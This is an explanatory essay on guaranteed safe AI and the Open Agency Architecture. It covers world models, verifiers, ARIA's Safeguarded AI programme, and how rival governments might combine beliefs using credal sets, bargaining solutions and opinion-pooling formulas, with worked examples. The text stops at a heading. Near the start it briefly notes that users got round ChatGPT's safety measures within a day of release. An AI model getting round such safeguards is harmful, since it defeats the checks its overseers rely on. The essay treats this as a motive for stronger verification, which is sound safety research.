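# Merging rival parties' beliefs in AI world models with credal sets and bargaining solutions

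## What a safety proof assumes, and what two governments can dispute

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches in which developers give an AI system a mathematical guarantee of safety, such as a proof that the probability of serious harm stays below a stated level. It extends formal verification, the practice of proving that a program or chip meets its requirements, to systems that act in the physical and social world. Any such guarantee depends on a description of the world and a definition of safety, and people have to decide on both.

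A company that answers to a single regulator can let that regulator decide how likely a danger is and how much risk to accept. Governments that want to control a powerful AI system jointly, or to rely on each other's assurances about separate systems, may disagree on both questions and have no such arbiter. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to build one proof from the beliefs and goals of several *parties*, meaning governments and any other stakeholders whose views enter the joint model. They draw on statistics to combine probabilities and on economics to strike a bargain. Whether every party would have reason to accept the result depends first on which parts of a safety proof are mathematics and which are judgement.

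### World model, specification, verifier

The framework comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen other researchers. They point out that testers who find no failure may have missed one. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Tests also provide little evidence about conditions that differ from the test conditions, and a powerful AI system is likely to create new conditions when it is used. Their alternative has three components.

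The *world model* is a formal description of how the system's actions change the world. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a probability distribution over the possible next states and what the system would observe in each. Where the evidence supports no single distribution, it may return a set of them, called a credal set if it is closed and convex. Human behaviour is the standard example. Nobody can predict people exactly, so the modellers list a class of possible behaviours and require the proof to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would give. The ranking starts with no world model, moves up to a black-box simulator learned from data, and ends with causal models that human experts have fully audited and models that provably respect the laws of physics.

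The *safety specification* formally states which outcomes are unacceptable and how improbable they must be. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives the example of an upper bound on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed had the controller done nothing.

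The *verifier* takes the world model, the specification and a *policy*, which is a rule for what the AI system does in each situation, and computes or bounds how far the policy meets the specification in that model. In the formal definition, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies in "some permissible set". The definition does not specify that set, so the signatories to a treaty have to choose it as their limit on risk.

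### The part that anyone can check

In the strongest case, a verifier produces a *certificate*, a mathematical object that proves the policy meets the specification in the world model and that a small program can check. Checking a proof can be much easier than finding it. Discovering that 8,051 is not prime takes some searching, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. Similarly, finding a proof may need a very capable AI system, while Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that the program that checks it would take a few hundred lines of human-written code.

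Rival governments can each write their own proof checker and run it on their own machines, so neither has to trust the other's laboratory or the AI system that found the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, which several states could ratify largely because each could verify that the others were not diverting their nuclear activities to military use.

A proof can settle a dispute only near the top of the scale of verifiers, which runs from level 0 to level 10. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Levels 6 and 7 give estimates that become correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, so two parties could still dispute whether a given run was long enough. Even a valid certificate does not show that the system in the data centre is the one the proof describes.

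The nuclear comparison fits the verifier better than it fits the other two components. An inspector can weigh stored nuclear material, but a model of what an AI system will do to an economy or a power grid contains probabilities that nobody can measure with an instrument. The parties have to agree on these probabilities before a proof can use them.

### Where judgement enters

Advocates of the approach acknowledge this. Dalrymple wrote that teams of humans must audit the mathematical models, because the models serve as the "root of trust" for everything certified against them. Progress in AI has since made this dependence more important. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised machine-learning work, since Dalrymple now expected general frontier models to acquire many of the needed abilities. In *Safeguarded AI*,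 the programme's rewritten thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann wrote that as the search for proofs scales up, trust in the results depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. If proofs become easy to produce, two governments will have little left to dispute except the models, specifications and assumptions behind them.

Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules, and that it would be very difficult for any software system to obtain models and data about initial conditions accurate enough to support strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said one class of proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.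 *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but describes formal world models as still challenging to construct.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model in which the temperature stays below 50 degrees leaves the actual temperature open, and a proof that relies only on that bound is sound as long as the bound is true. Such a deliberately loose model is called a sound overapproximation. Hatfield-Dodds replied that it was "risible" to claim that overapproximations could be both sound and non-vacuous, that is, loose enough to be true and still tight enough to prove anything of interest. This objection is especially relevant when there are two parties, because modellers can often make a model acceptable to both by loosening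 it, and each loosening weakens what can be proved.

Another defence is to shrink the model. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, answered Hatfield-Dodds with the example of DNA synthesis machines. He wrote that nobody was proposing that software should work out which sequences are dangerous to humans. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would cover only the narrower claim that the machine makes nothing off the list. I think this is the more convincing defence for a single jurisdiction, but it moves the judgement from the model to the board, so two governments with separate boards would have separate lists.

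Parties that otherwise agree on a model can still differ over how far to trust it. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each time step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The proof does not establish ε, so the parties can choose different values. With daily steps for a year, a party that sets ε at 1 in 100,000 must allow about a 0.4% chance that the guarantee fails because the model is wrong. A party that sets it at 1 in 10,000 must allow about 3.6%, well above a treaty limit of 1%.

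### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Some of these disagreements concern facts, such as how likely a particular failure is and how people would react to it. Two governments may answer these questions differently because they have seen different evidence or weigh the same evidence differently, but the questions have correct answers, and further evidence could in principle bring the governments to agree. Other disagreements concern values, such as what counts as harm and how much risk of it is tolerable. Evidence can inform these judgments but can't settle them, so two governments with identical forecasts could still disagree.

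Governments can dispute how a safety specification defines harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition as a starting point. Each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and the modellers also set a default utility, the level that is normal in the context. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some other available action would have led to a better one. Suppose an AI system running a power grid cuts off one district for six hours when it could have kept the power on. The cut is a harm in a country where the supply never fails, because the outcome falls below the default. In a country with daily outages, six hours without power may be normal, and then the cut doesn't count as harm under the same definition. The two governments can agree on every physical event and still disagree about whether the system broke its specification.

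Value judgements enter the world model as well as the specification. In that definition, the default utility is part of the causal model, so a party that accepts the model as science also accepts a view of what people are entitled to expect. The framework also requires the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, so a party that counts lost livelihoods as harm needs a model that includes a labour market, while a party that counts only physical injury does not.

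### Two governments and one hazard

A small example makes the factual kind of dispute exact. Governments A and B are considering an AI system that they would govern jointly. Engineers suspect a hidden hazard, H, which may or may not be real. The governments can choose a wide deployment, W, or a limited one, L. They agree on the probability that each leads to a serious accident within a year:

| | If H is real | If H is not real |
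|---|---|---|
| Wide deployment (W) | 4% | 0.1% |
| Limited deployment (L) | 0.5% | 0.1% |

They also agree on what a serious accident is, and their draft treaty permits an accident probability of at most 1%. They disagree only about how likely H is to be real. A puts the probability between 0.05 and 0.15, and B puts it between 0.30 and 0.50.

Write p for the probability of H. The overall accident probability averages the two columns, weighted by p and 1 − p. For the wide deployment this gives

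0.04p + 0.001(1 − p) = 0.001 + 0.039p,

and for the limited deployment

0.005p + 0.001(1 − p) = 0.001 + 0.004p.

W meets the treaty's limit only if 0.001 + 0.039p is at most 0.01, which means that p is at most 0.009/0.039, or about 0.23. L meets it whatever p is, since even certainty that H is real gives only 0.5%. The cut-off of 0.23 falls in the gap between the two governments' ranges:

| Value of p | Accident probability under W | Accident probability under L |
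|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (A's lowest) | 0.295% | 0.12% |
| 0.15 (A's highest) | 0.685% | 0.16% |
| 0.30 (B's lowest) | 1.27% | 0.22% |
| 0.50 (B's highest) | 2.05% | 0.30% |

Suppose that A now produces a certificate for W. It assumes that p is at most 0.15, derives an accident probability of at most 0.685%, and concludes that W complies with the treaty. B runs its own checker and finds no error. But B does not believe the premise, so the certificate gives B no reason to think W is safe. B can also issue its own certificate, which assumes that p is at least 0.30, derives an accident probability of at least 1.27%, and concludes that W breaches the treaty. A's checker will accept that one too. The two proofs do not contradict each other, because each is a correct deduction from a premise that the other government rejects. More computing power or a better theorem prover would not resolve the dispute,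 which is about the value of p.

Evidence about H might change this. A test that moved B's whole range below 0.23 would make W acceptable to both governments, and one that moved A's range above 0.23 would rule W out for both. A different limit could also remove the conflict. At 2.5%, both governments could certify W even though they disagree about H, and at 0.25% neither could. But the limit is a choice about values, and a government that proposed raising it because W would otherwise fail would be asking the other to accept more risk to get an agreement.

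The treaty is hypothetical. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis envisaged a global mechanism through which several actors could verify certificates from one another's AI systems. Two years later, Ammann judged timely international consensus on such a scheme less likely, and the programme shifted towards making society more resilient. Her version still lists A and B's problem among its open research questions: how groups of stakeholders should deliberate over acceptable risk, and which bargaining solutions could combine their preferences when information about them is incomplete.

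## How the Open Agency Architecture would use several parties' models and goals

The bargaining question in Ammann's thesis predates ARIA's programme. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, raised it in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The post describes how a coalition could build one very powerful AI system together and have software calculate a compromise between its members. He called the post an early draft, and in March 2024 he added a note that his ARIA thesis had largely superseded it. But the post explains the individual steps in more detail than that thesis does.

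The system was meant to protect humanity from more dangerous AI for a limited time, while researchers worked out how to build AI that people could trust indefinitely. The name comes from Eric Drexler's open agency model, in which separate AI services with limited roles do the work that others imagine a single AI agent doing. Kolly and Segerie compare the result to an international organisation in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (April 2023).

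### From the agenda to trained policies

The process would begin with an agenda-setting system that helps the coalition's representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. At this stage, Governments A and B would agree that their options are the wide deployment W and the limited deployment L, and decide whether their 1% limit on the probability of a serious accident is negotiable.

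AI services called modellers would then write the world model in a formal language, and people would review it much as programmers review code. Some modellers would look for weak points by generating courses of events that the model permits but that would greatly surprise its human reviewers. The reviewers could then decide whether the model or their own expectation was wrong. The model would be *infra-Bayesian*, which here means that it uses credal sets and that a planner judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set.

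The coalition would keep its model in a version-control system, like those programmers use to track changes to shared code. The system would record each edit, who had reviewed it, where people defer to one another and "where they agree to disagree". Governments A and B could both keep their own ranges there for p, the probability that hazard H is real. This is the only step in the 2022 post where a factual dispute between parties appears, and Dalrymple does not explain what the later steps do with it.

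Other AI services, the elicitors, would help people express their goals in the formal language of the world model. Some elicitors would look for outcomes that satisfy everything a party has asked for but that the party would still strongly reject. A second version-control system would store the goals, which people would have to revise whenever the model changed. It matters to the parties that the model comes before the goals, because a government can only ask for things that the model's language can express.

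Dalrymple wanted a short list of goals. Kolly and Segerie explain that most of them would be prohibitions, such as not raising anyone's probability of dying, because the aim is to avoid catastrophe without settling every question of value. Many would forbid the system to cross a boundary, such as the one around a person's body. Dalrymple accepted that the system could therefore protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. A short list reduces the number of values rival governments must agree on, but it does not resolve their disagreement over p.

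Once the coalition had a model and a set of goals, it would train policies inside the model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, using many weightings of the goals. In the example, a weighting that favours the benefits of wide use might produce W, and one that favours caution might produce L.

A verified simulator would test the policies during training by searching for the worst course of events that the model allows. It would use a branch-and-bound algorithm, which divides the possibilities into groups and discards a group once it can prove that nothing in it is worse than a case already found. AI systems would suggest where to look first, and bad suggestions would slow the search but would not make its answer wrong.

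The parties would still have to agree on the range of models to search. W stays within the treaty's limit over A's range for p but breaches it over B's, and the simulator would compute both results correctly.

### The bargain, the vote and the deployment

A bargaining solver would next calculate how much each stakeholder gains from each policy and select "a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution". An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative is better for one party and worse for none. This rules out wasteful compromises but often leaves several candidates. If A prefers W and B prefers L, both deployments are Pareto optimal, because switching from either one to the other hurts someone. A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing among them, and Dalrymple does not specify which rule to use.

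The solver would also use randomness from a source that anyone can verify. He gives the example of drand, a service through which independent organisations jointly publish random numbers. He does not explain what the randomness is for, but it is probably for a lottery over policies, in which the parties agree to adopt W with one probability and L with another. Such a lottery would let two governments compromise over a deployment they cannot divide, and a public source would stop either of them from repeating the draw until it liked the result.

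Stakeholders would review the solver's proposed policy before deciding whether to deploy it, using reports on the policy and on how the world would probably develop without it. Dalrymple suggests a weighted majority vote, or some other procedure that a weighted majority prefers. With two governments this could be a poor safeguard, because A could approve W alone if it held 60% of the votes. Pareto optimality would not protect B either, since a Pareto optimal outcome can still leave one party worse off than if it had never joined. B might see this in the reports but would have no veto.

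After approval, a top-level policy would make broad decisions and delegate detailed work to narrower policies with short time limits. Dalrymple wrote in 2022 that the founding coalition might limit the top-level policy itself to some number of decades. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a week, after which people could delete the policy and repeat the process. This difference would matter to a hesitant government, which could accept a doubtful estimate of p far more easily for a week's trial than for decades.

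### Whose beliefs the credal sets hold

The 2022 post includes both credal sets and a bargaining solver, but its plan is narrower than putting rival beliefs into a credal set and then bargaining. In a footnote, Dalrymple introduces credal sets as a way to represent *Knightian uncertainty*, to which nobody can justifiably assign a single probability. One reader explained in the comments that the coalition treats its model as a convex set of models that, with luck, contains something close to reality, and proves that the policy behaves well in all of them. Kolly and Segerie add that the set would have to cover competing scientific theories. In each case the set represents what the coalition as a whole does not know, and neither account gives A and B separate places in it.

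In the annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, much of which Dalrymple wrote, he explicitly allows for differing beliefs. He says the scheme would collect separate goals "and even differing world-models" from several stakeholders, and apply a bargaining solution to the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-optimal policies. He does not say how the differing models would be combined, or whether they would need to be.

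At least two designs fit this description. The solver could evaluate every policy for A with A's model and for B with B's, then apply a bargaining solution to the results without merging the models. It would then accept both A's assessment that W is within the treaty's limit and B's assessment that W is a breach. Alternatively, the modellers could first combine the two models, and the solver would evaluate each policy for both governments in the combined model. Separate evaluation respects each government's beliefs but leaves open which model the safety proof should use. Merging the models gives the proof a single premise, though either government may reject it.

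Dalrymple also sketched a third arrangement in the comments on his 2022 post. When a reader objected that the plan was far too ambitious, he agreed that work should start with much simpler worlds. Forecasters would write very simple models of what each action leads to, and a broader group of stakeholders would say how much they value each outcome. Stakeholders would have no say over the forecasters' models, which would suit parties that trust the same forecasters.

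The texts are no more specific about the bargain. The best-known bargaining rule, the Nash solution, maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. It does not appear in the 2022 post, the 2023 explanation, the 2024 thesis, ARIA's 2024 call for proposals on this subject or the 2026 thesis. The 2023 roadmap comes closest to naming a mechanism. It describes a bargaining procedure "a bit like the S-process", which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to divide grant money according to several advisers' valuations.

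In Ammann's 2026 thesis, "merging" refers to version control. When two AI agents have edited the same formal object, the software combines their edits or identifies the constraint that prevents combining them. Such a tool could show A and B that their entries for p are incompatible, but they already know that. Describing the Open Agency Architecture as Nash bargaining over merged credal sets therefore adds two components that Dalrymple left open, the use of Nash bargaining and the merging of credal sets.

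### Who bargains, and why they would join

Kolly and Segerie also described the plan as a political bargain in place of a solution to *outer alignment*, the problem of giving an AI system goals that capture what people want. They asked who the stakeholders would be, listing countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies and future generations as candidates. They then asked who would represent each stakeholder, how much weight each would have, and how to measure its gains and losses in each scenario.

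These questions affect the result. If the coalition admits a third government that shares B's view of H, a compromise between W and L will probably move towards L, even though nobody has learned anything new about H. A's expected gain from W also depends on how likely A thinks an accident is, so a solver can't measure gains without deciding whose probabilities to use. Dalrymple acknowledged part of the problem in the annex, writing that anyone who imposed the architecture would also have to say something substantive about who gets high bargaining power. He mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives.

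Dalrymple's case for joining a coalition was that decision-makers would find it more acceptable than a race if they could see how it would govern the result to everyone's benefit. For this to work, they must believe that a race carries a real risk of catastrophe even for the winner. He put numbers on a similar argument in his 2024 thesis, where two players each choose between safe design and mainstream AI development. He assumed that mainstream development ends in an accident with probability 50% and safe design with probability 0.6%. He also assumed that safe design would earn only about 17% of the usual returns for its first ten years, and that a player who chose it alone would win the race only 5% of the time.

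The payoffs run from 0 for an accident to 1 for winning the race with mainstream AI that causes no accident:

| | Other player chooses safe design | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| You choose safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| You choose mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players choose safe design, neither gains by switching alone, so the pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium*, which is a different concept from the Nash bargaining solution. Mainstream development by both players is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched to safe design alone would fall from 0.28 to 0.08. The players therefore need some assurance about each other before they cooperate, and shared proof checking is supposed to provide it.

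However, both players in this model put the accident probability at 50%. Suppose one government puts it at 20% but accepts the other figures. It would then value abandoning safe design while the other side keeps to it at about 0.79, compared with 0.66 for cooperating. The break-even point is about 34%. A government with a lower estimate would have reason to leave the coalition even if it trusted the other side completely, so better verification would not change its mind. Disagreement about facts can therefore prevent a coalition from forming, as well as divide its members later.

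### From the post to ARIA's programme

Dalrymple carried the bargaining idea into Safeguarded AI, which ARIA backed with £59 million. His 2024 thesis included a "sociotechnical gate", where diverse groups of stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risks, with the help of quantitative bargaining solutions, and decide whether each deployment should go ahead. He included it because a recipe for making AI systems obey arbitrary specifications is risky if the people affected have had too little say in those specifications. The gate was supposed to ensure that expected benefits exceed expected risks, which A and B would calculate with different values of p.

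ARIA later moved the task into a strand called sociotechnical integration, and in October 2024 it invited researchers in economics, law, and the social and political sciences to apply. The whole strand had £3.4 million for two to six teams over up to 18 months, and ARIA planned another £1 million for later work on the systems' effects on society. Bargaining was one of five example problems, along with public deliberation, tools for governing AI in society, the governance of the organisations that build it, and the distribution of its economic benefits.

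The call included the question of which mechanisms could best handle "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". It suggested combining several specifications into a single score for each course of events, or searching the Pareto frontier for a policy that implements the bargain in a reasonable number of steps. Its list of differences did not include beliefs, so it covered the part of the 2023 annex about goals but not the part about world models.

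ARIA funded six teams in 2025. The project closest to the bargaining question is led by Markus Brill of the University of Warwick. It uses social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, to aggregate safety preferences. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI leads a project on AI that follows the law, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads one on writing specifications through public deliberation. The other three are on privacy-preserving verification, formal models of society, and the governance of AI research organisations. None of the six has conflicting world models as its stated subject.

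Credal sets belonged to a separate theory strand, where ARIA lists 22 projects, including one led by Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism. The projects were meant to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models that represent different sources of uncertainty. Mathematicians who knew how to represent imprecise beliefs were therefore working in a different part of the programme from social scientists who knew how to combine preferences, and ARIA had not explicitly asked either group to combine parties' beliefs.

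In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's £18 million machine-learning strand shortly before it was due to choose a team. The strand would have trained the policies that a bargaining solver chooses among. Dalrymple had told colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody, and ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA moved the money into its tools for writing models and checking proofs.

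ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. At the end of April, ARIA (2026) reported that Dalrymple had handed the programme to Ammann after almost three years in charge. Dalrymple remains technical adviser to the programme, which is due to end in late 2027. Ammann's May 2026 thesis keeps the sociotechnical strand, but its bargaining question is about parties who have incomplete information about each other's preferences and attitudes to risk. A and B, by contrast, know each other's positions and disagree about the hazard.

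### What exists and what does not

The early steps are furthest along. ARIA is building and testing its open-source toolkit. One of its teams, led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. This resembles the modelling step of the 2022 post but covers only one industry. The cybersecurity projects will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. These proofs involve far fewer disputed probabilities than a model of society would.

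The later steps are still only proposals. ARIA's programme pages and the 2026 thesis describe no working bargaining solver and no demonstration of parties with different world models agreeing on a policy. The roadmap by Kolly and Segerie, the critics of 2023, included a toy version of Super Mario that used credal sets in place of ordinary probabilities. In a later review, one of the two regretted that nobody had built it after two years, and gave the lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers more often. A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy replied that neither of them could work out what the game was supposed to be.

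Other researchers have looked for a more gradual route, such as the Gaia Network, a December 2023 proposal subtitled "a practical, incremental pathway to Open Agency Architecture". The dispute between A and B, though, is already small. It involves two policies and one disputed number, so a spreadsheet could evaluate every option once someone decided what to do with the two ranges for p. Dalrymple never gave a rule for that decision.

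## Pooling several probability distributions into one

The simplest option for Governments A and B is to replace their two ranges for p, the probability that hazard H is real, with one number. An *opinion pool* is a rule that combines several parties' probability distributions into one. Statisticians had proposed many such rules by the mid-1980s, and *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) includes an annotated bibliography of them. If both governments accepted a pool, the world model would contain one value of p, and a verifier could prove one bound from it.

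The pooling methods below take a single estimate of p from each party, so this section uses the midpoints of their ranges, 0.10 for A and 0.40 for B. At these values, A expects a 0.49% chance of a serious accident under the wide deployment W, and B expects 1.66%. The treaty allows 1%, so W complies only if the pooled value of p is at most 0.23.

### Three formulas

A *world*, written ω, is a complete description of how things might be, and Pᵢ(ω) is the probability that party i gives to it. The smallest version of the example has two worlds, one in which H is real and one in which it is not. Each party also has a non-negative weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1.

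The *linear pool* is a weighted average:

P(ω) = w₁P₁(ω) + … + wₙPₙ(ω)

The *geometric pool*, also called the logarithmic pool, multiplies the probabilities after raising each to the power of its weight:

P(ω) = c · P₁(ω)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(ω)^wₙ

The constant c rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With only two worlds, this pooling method averages the parties' *log-odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds.

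The *multiplicative pool* multiplies the probabilities without averaging them:

P(ω) = c · P₀(ω) · P₁(ω) · … · Pₙ(ω)

The parties fix the distribution P₀ in advance. A party's *prior* is the distribution it held before any of them gathered private evidence. If all the parties started from the same prior, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, choose P₀ so that this prior counts only once. For two parties, P₀ is then proportional to one divided by the prior.

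With equal weights, the linear pool of A's 0.10 and B's 0.40 is 0.25. For the geometric pool, A's odds are 1/9 and B's are 2/3. The square root of their product is 0.272, which corresponds to a probability of 0.214. The multiplicative result depends on the prior, so the table gives two cases.

| Pool | Pooled p | Accident probability under W | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 0.25 | 1.075% | No |
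| Geometric, equal weights | 0.214 | 0.93% | Yes |
| Multiplicative, prior 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.37% | Yes |
| Multiplicative, prior 0.05 | 0.585 | 2.38% | No |

Even if the two governments agreed on the estimates, the equal weights and the treaty's limit, whether W is legal would still depend on which pooling formula they chose.

This conflict would not appear if the cut-off were one half. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world* that, for two reports, the equal-weight average, the geometric pool and the multiplicative pool with a prior of one half all exceed 1/2 exactly when the reports add up to more than 1. All three therefore get the same score in a comparison that only counts correct yes-or-no answers at that threshold. Safety limits set the cut-off much lower, where the pools give different answers.

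### What each formula assumes about the disagreement

Tammet and colleagues also describe when each rule is exactly right. Averaging is right when the two reports describe alternative cases and only one applies. In their example, the answer to a question about "Cambridge" is yes with probability 0.30 if the name means the English city and 0.80 if it means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the probability of yes is 0.55. Likewise, if A's estimate follows from one theory of how H arises and B's from a rival theory, the linear pool is correct when each weight equals the probability that the corresponding theory is true.

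Multiplying the distributions is right when the parties started from the same prior and have independent evidence about the same case. Two reports of 0.8, each based on separate evidence and a prior of one half, combine to 0.94. The geometric pool is right in less common cases, such as when both sources report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies, or when the parties want the conclusion they would draw from the average of two equal samples. If one test run finds 12 failures in 20 tasks and another finds 18 in 20, pooling the resulting distributions geometrically gives the same answer as a single run with 15 failures in 20. Multiplying them gives the answer for 30 failures in 40, which is correct only if the runs used different tasks.

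Dietrich and List support geometric pooling when all parties have the same information but interpret it differently, and multiplicative pooling when each party's information is private apart from a common background. Suppose every expert on a climate panel gives an event a probability of 0.9, and each has separate evidence that raised the figure from a much lower prior. Together the experts have more evidence than any one of them, so the panel's probability should be above 0.9.

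The same reasoning explains the last two rows of the table. If both governments started at 0.05, each has since found evidence for H, and together they should give it a higher probability than either does alone. If they started at 0.5, both have found evidence against it. The two estimates are the same either way, but the verdict on W changes at a prior of about 0.20. A and B would therefore have to agree on what they believed before they saw any evidence.

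Multiplying the parties' probabilities is dangerous when they share information. A and B took their accident probabilities for each deployment from the same engineers. If the modellers list four worlds (H real or not, accident or no accident) and apply the multiplicative pool with a uniform P₀, equal for every world, the shared figures count twice, as if two laboratories had found them independently. The pooled accident probability for W then falls to about 0.011%, far below either government's own estimate.

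Real governments would usually fall between these cases. They might share the engineers' reports but keep intelligence assessments to themselves. Dietrich and List note that when some parties share information that others lack, neither the geometric nor the multiplicative pool is justified, and the parties need a more complicated rule. They would also need to know which information they have in common, which governments may be unwilling to reveal.

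### Properties that conflict

Another approach is to list the properties a fair or rational pool should have and see which formulas have them. *Unanimity* means that if all parties hold the same distribution, the pool returns it. *Event-wise independence* means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the parties' probabilities for that event. *Marginalisation* means that pooling the full models and then reading off an event's probability gives the same answer as pooling only the parties' probabilities for that event. K. J. McConway proved in 1981 that marginalisation and event-wise independence are equivalent. *External Bayesianity* means that when all parties receive the same new evidence, updating on it before pooling gives the same result as updating after.

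| | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| Event-wise independence, marginalisation | Yes | No | No |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | No |

The table leaves out *dictatorial* pools, which give one party all the weight and simply return its opinion.

Under event-wise independence, an official can't change the pooled probability of an accident by adding other events to the agenda or removing them. The geometric pool lacks this protection. Pooling p first gives an accident probability of 0.934% for W, while pooling the two governments' accident probabilities directly gives 0.903%. The linear pool gives 1.075% both ways. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2014) proposes treating some events as basic, pooling those, and deriving the rest. In the example, H would be basic and the accident derived.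 A treaty that used the geometric pool would have to name its basic events.

With more than two worlds, linear pools are the only pools that satisfy both event-wise independence and unanimity. Aczél and Wagner proved this in 1980 and McConway in 1981. The argument is easiest to follow with three worlds. Suppose the parties give the first world probabilities x = (x₁, x₂), the second world probabilities y = (y₁, y₂), and the third world whatever remains.

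1. By event-wise independence, the pooled probability of "the first or second world" depends only on x + y. Since the probabilities of separate worlds add, it must equal the pooled figure for x plus the pooled figure for y.
2. Set y to zero. Unanimity makes the second world's pooled probability zero, so the combined event follows the same function of x as the first world alone. By the same argument, it follows the same function as the second world. One function D therefore serves for all of them.
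3. D must satisfy D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y) and stay between 0 and 1. Only weighted sums do this, and unanimity makes the weights add up to 1.

One argument for the geometric pool is that it satisfies external Bayesianity, which means that pooling and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as updating and then pooling. Suppose a test produces a result that is four times as likely if H is real as if it is not. A and B can pool their probabilities to get 0.214 and then update, or update separately to 0.308 and 0.727 and then pool, and they get 0.521 either way. Updating multiplies each party's odds by 4, and the pool raises these factors to powers that add up to 1, so the pooled odds are also multiplied by 4.

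Under the linear pool, agreeing on 0.25 and then updating gives 0.571, while updating first and then averaging gives 0.517. The results differ because B had given the test result a higher probability than A had, in a ratio of 2.2 to 1.3. Updating the pooled distribution shifts weight to B in that ratio, while updating separately leaves the weights equal. Dietrich and List warn that someone who controls when information comes out could exploit such a gap. Here W breaches the 1% limit either way, with an accident probability of 2.33% if the governments pool first and 2.12% if they update first. If the limit were 2.2%, an official could make W legal by releasing the test result before the governments pooled their estimates.

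Christian Genest proved in 1984 that no pool can have marginalisation, external Bayesianity and unanimity unless it is dictatorial. This is because marginalisation and unanimity together force the pool to be linear, and a linear pool gives the same result whether the parties update on evidence before or after pooling only if one party has all the weight. Two governments can't use a pool in which one of them has no say, so they must give up one of the three properties. Unanimity is hard to give up when both sides have seen the same evidence, which leaves a choice between marginalisation, which protects against changes to the agenda, and external Bayesianity, which protects against the timing of disclosures.

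Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, state that only geometric pools satisfy both external Bayesianity and unanimity. Dietrich and List note that a generalised version, whose weights vary with the parties' opinions, also satisfies both. Ruling it out takes further technical conditions, which they don't find compelling in themselves.

### Pooling models with many parts

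Pooling can change how events in a world model depend on one another, even where the parties agree about those relationships. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, two people agree that two events are independent, meaning that learning whether one happens would not change the probability they give the other. One person gives both events a probability of 0.5, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. Averaging the two full distributions gives a probability of 0.365 that both events happen. If the events were still independent, it would be the product of their averaged probabilities, 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575. The pooled model therefore contains a small correlation that neither person believes in.

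When two parties agree that two events are independent, the geometric pool keeps them independent, but it can fail to do so when a third event depends on both. Suppose A and B agree that a software fault and a power surge are unrelated, and that either could cause an accident. The geometric pool of their models would generally link the fault to the surge. Pennock and Wellman prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that no method of combining beliefs can always keep a structure of this kind, even when everyone agrees on it. The most obvious way for two governments' modellers to merge their models is to pool each table of conditional probabilities separately. Pennock and Wellman also prove that essentially no rule of this kind gives a result that depends only on the overall distributions the models describe.

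They found a partial remedy in the geometric pool, which preserves the independencies represented by a *Markov network*, a model that links events without specifying which causes which. Governments could use such networks if they did not need to model the direction of cause. Dietrich and List question how much preserving independencies matters, since some hold only because of the particular probabilities. They think it more plausible to preserve the independencies that reflect the causal structure, which are the ones that matter to engineers working on a safety proof.

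The geometric pool has to be applied to whole worlds rather than event by event. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes three experts judging three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging log-odds separately for each event gives every event about 32.5%, so the three add up to less than 100%. Rescaling, as the formula above does, raises each to one third.

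### Which pools forecast better

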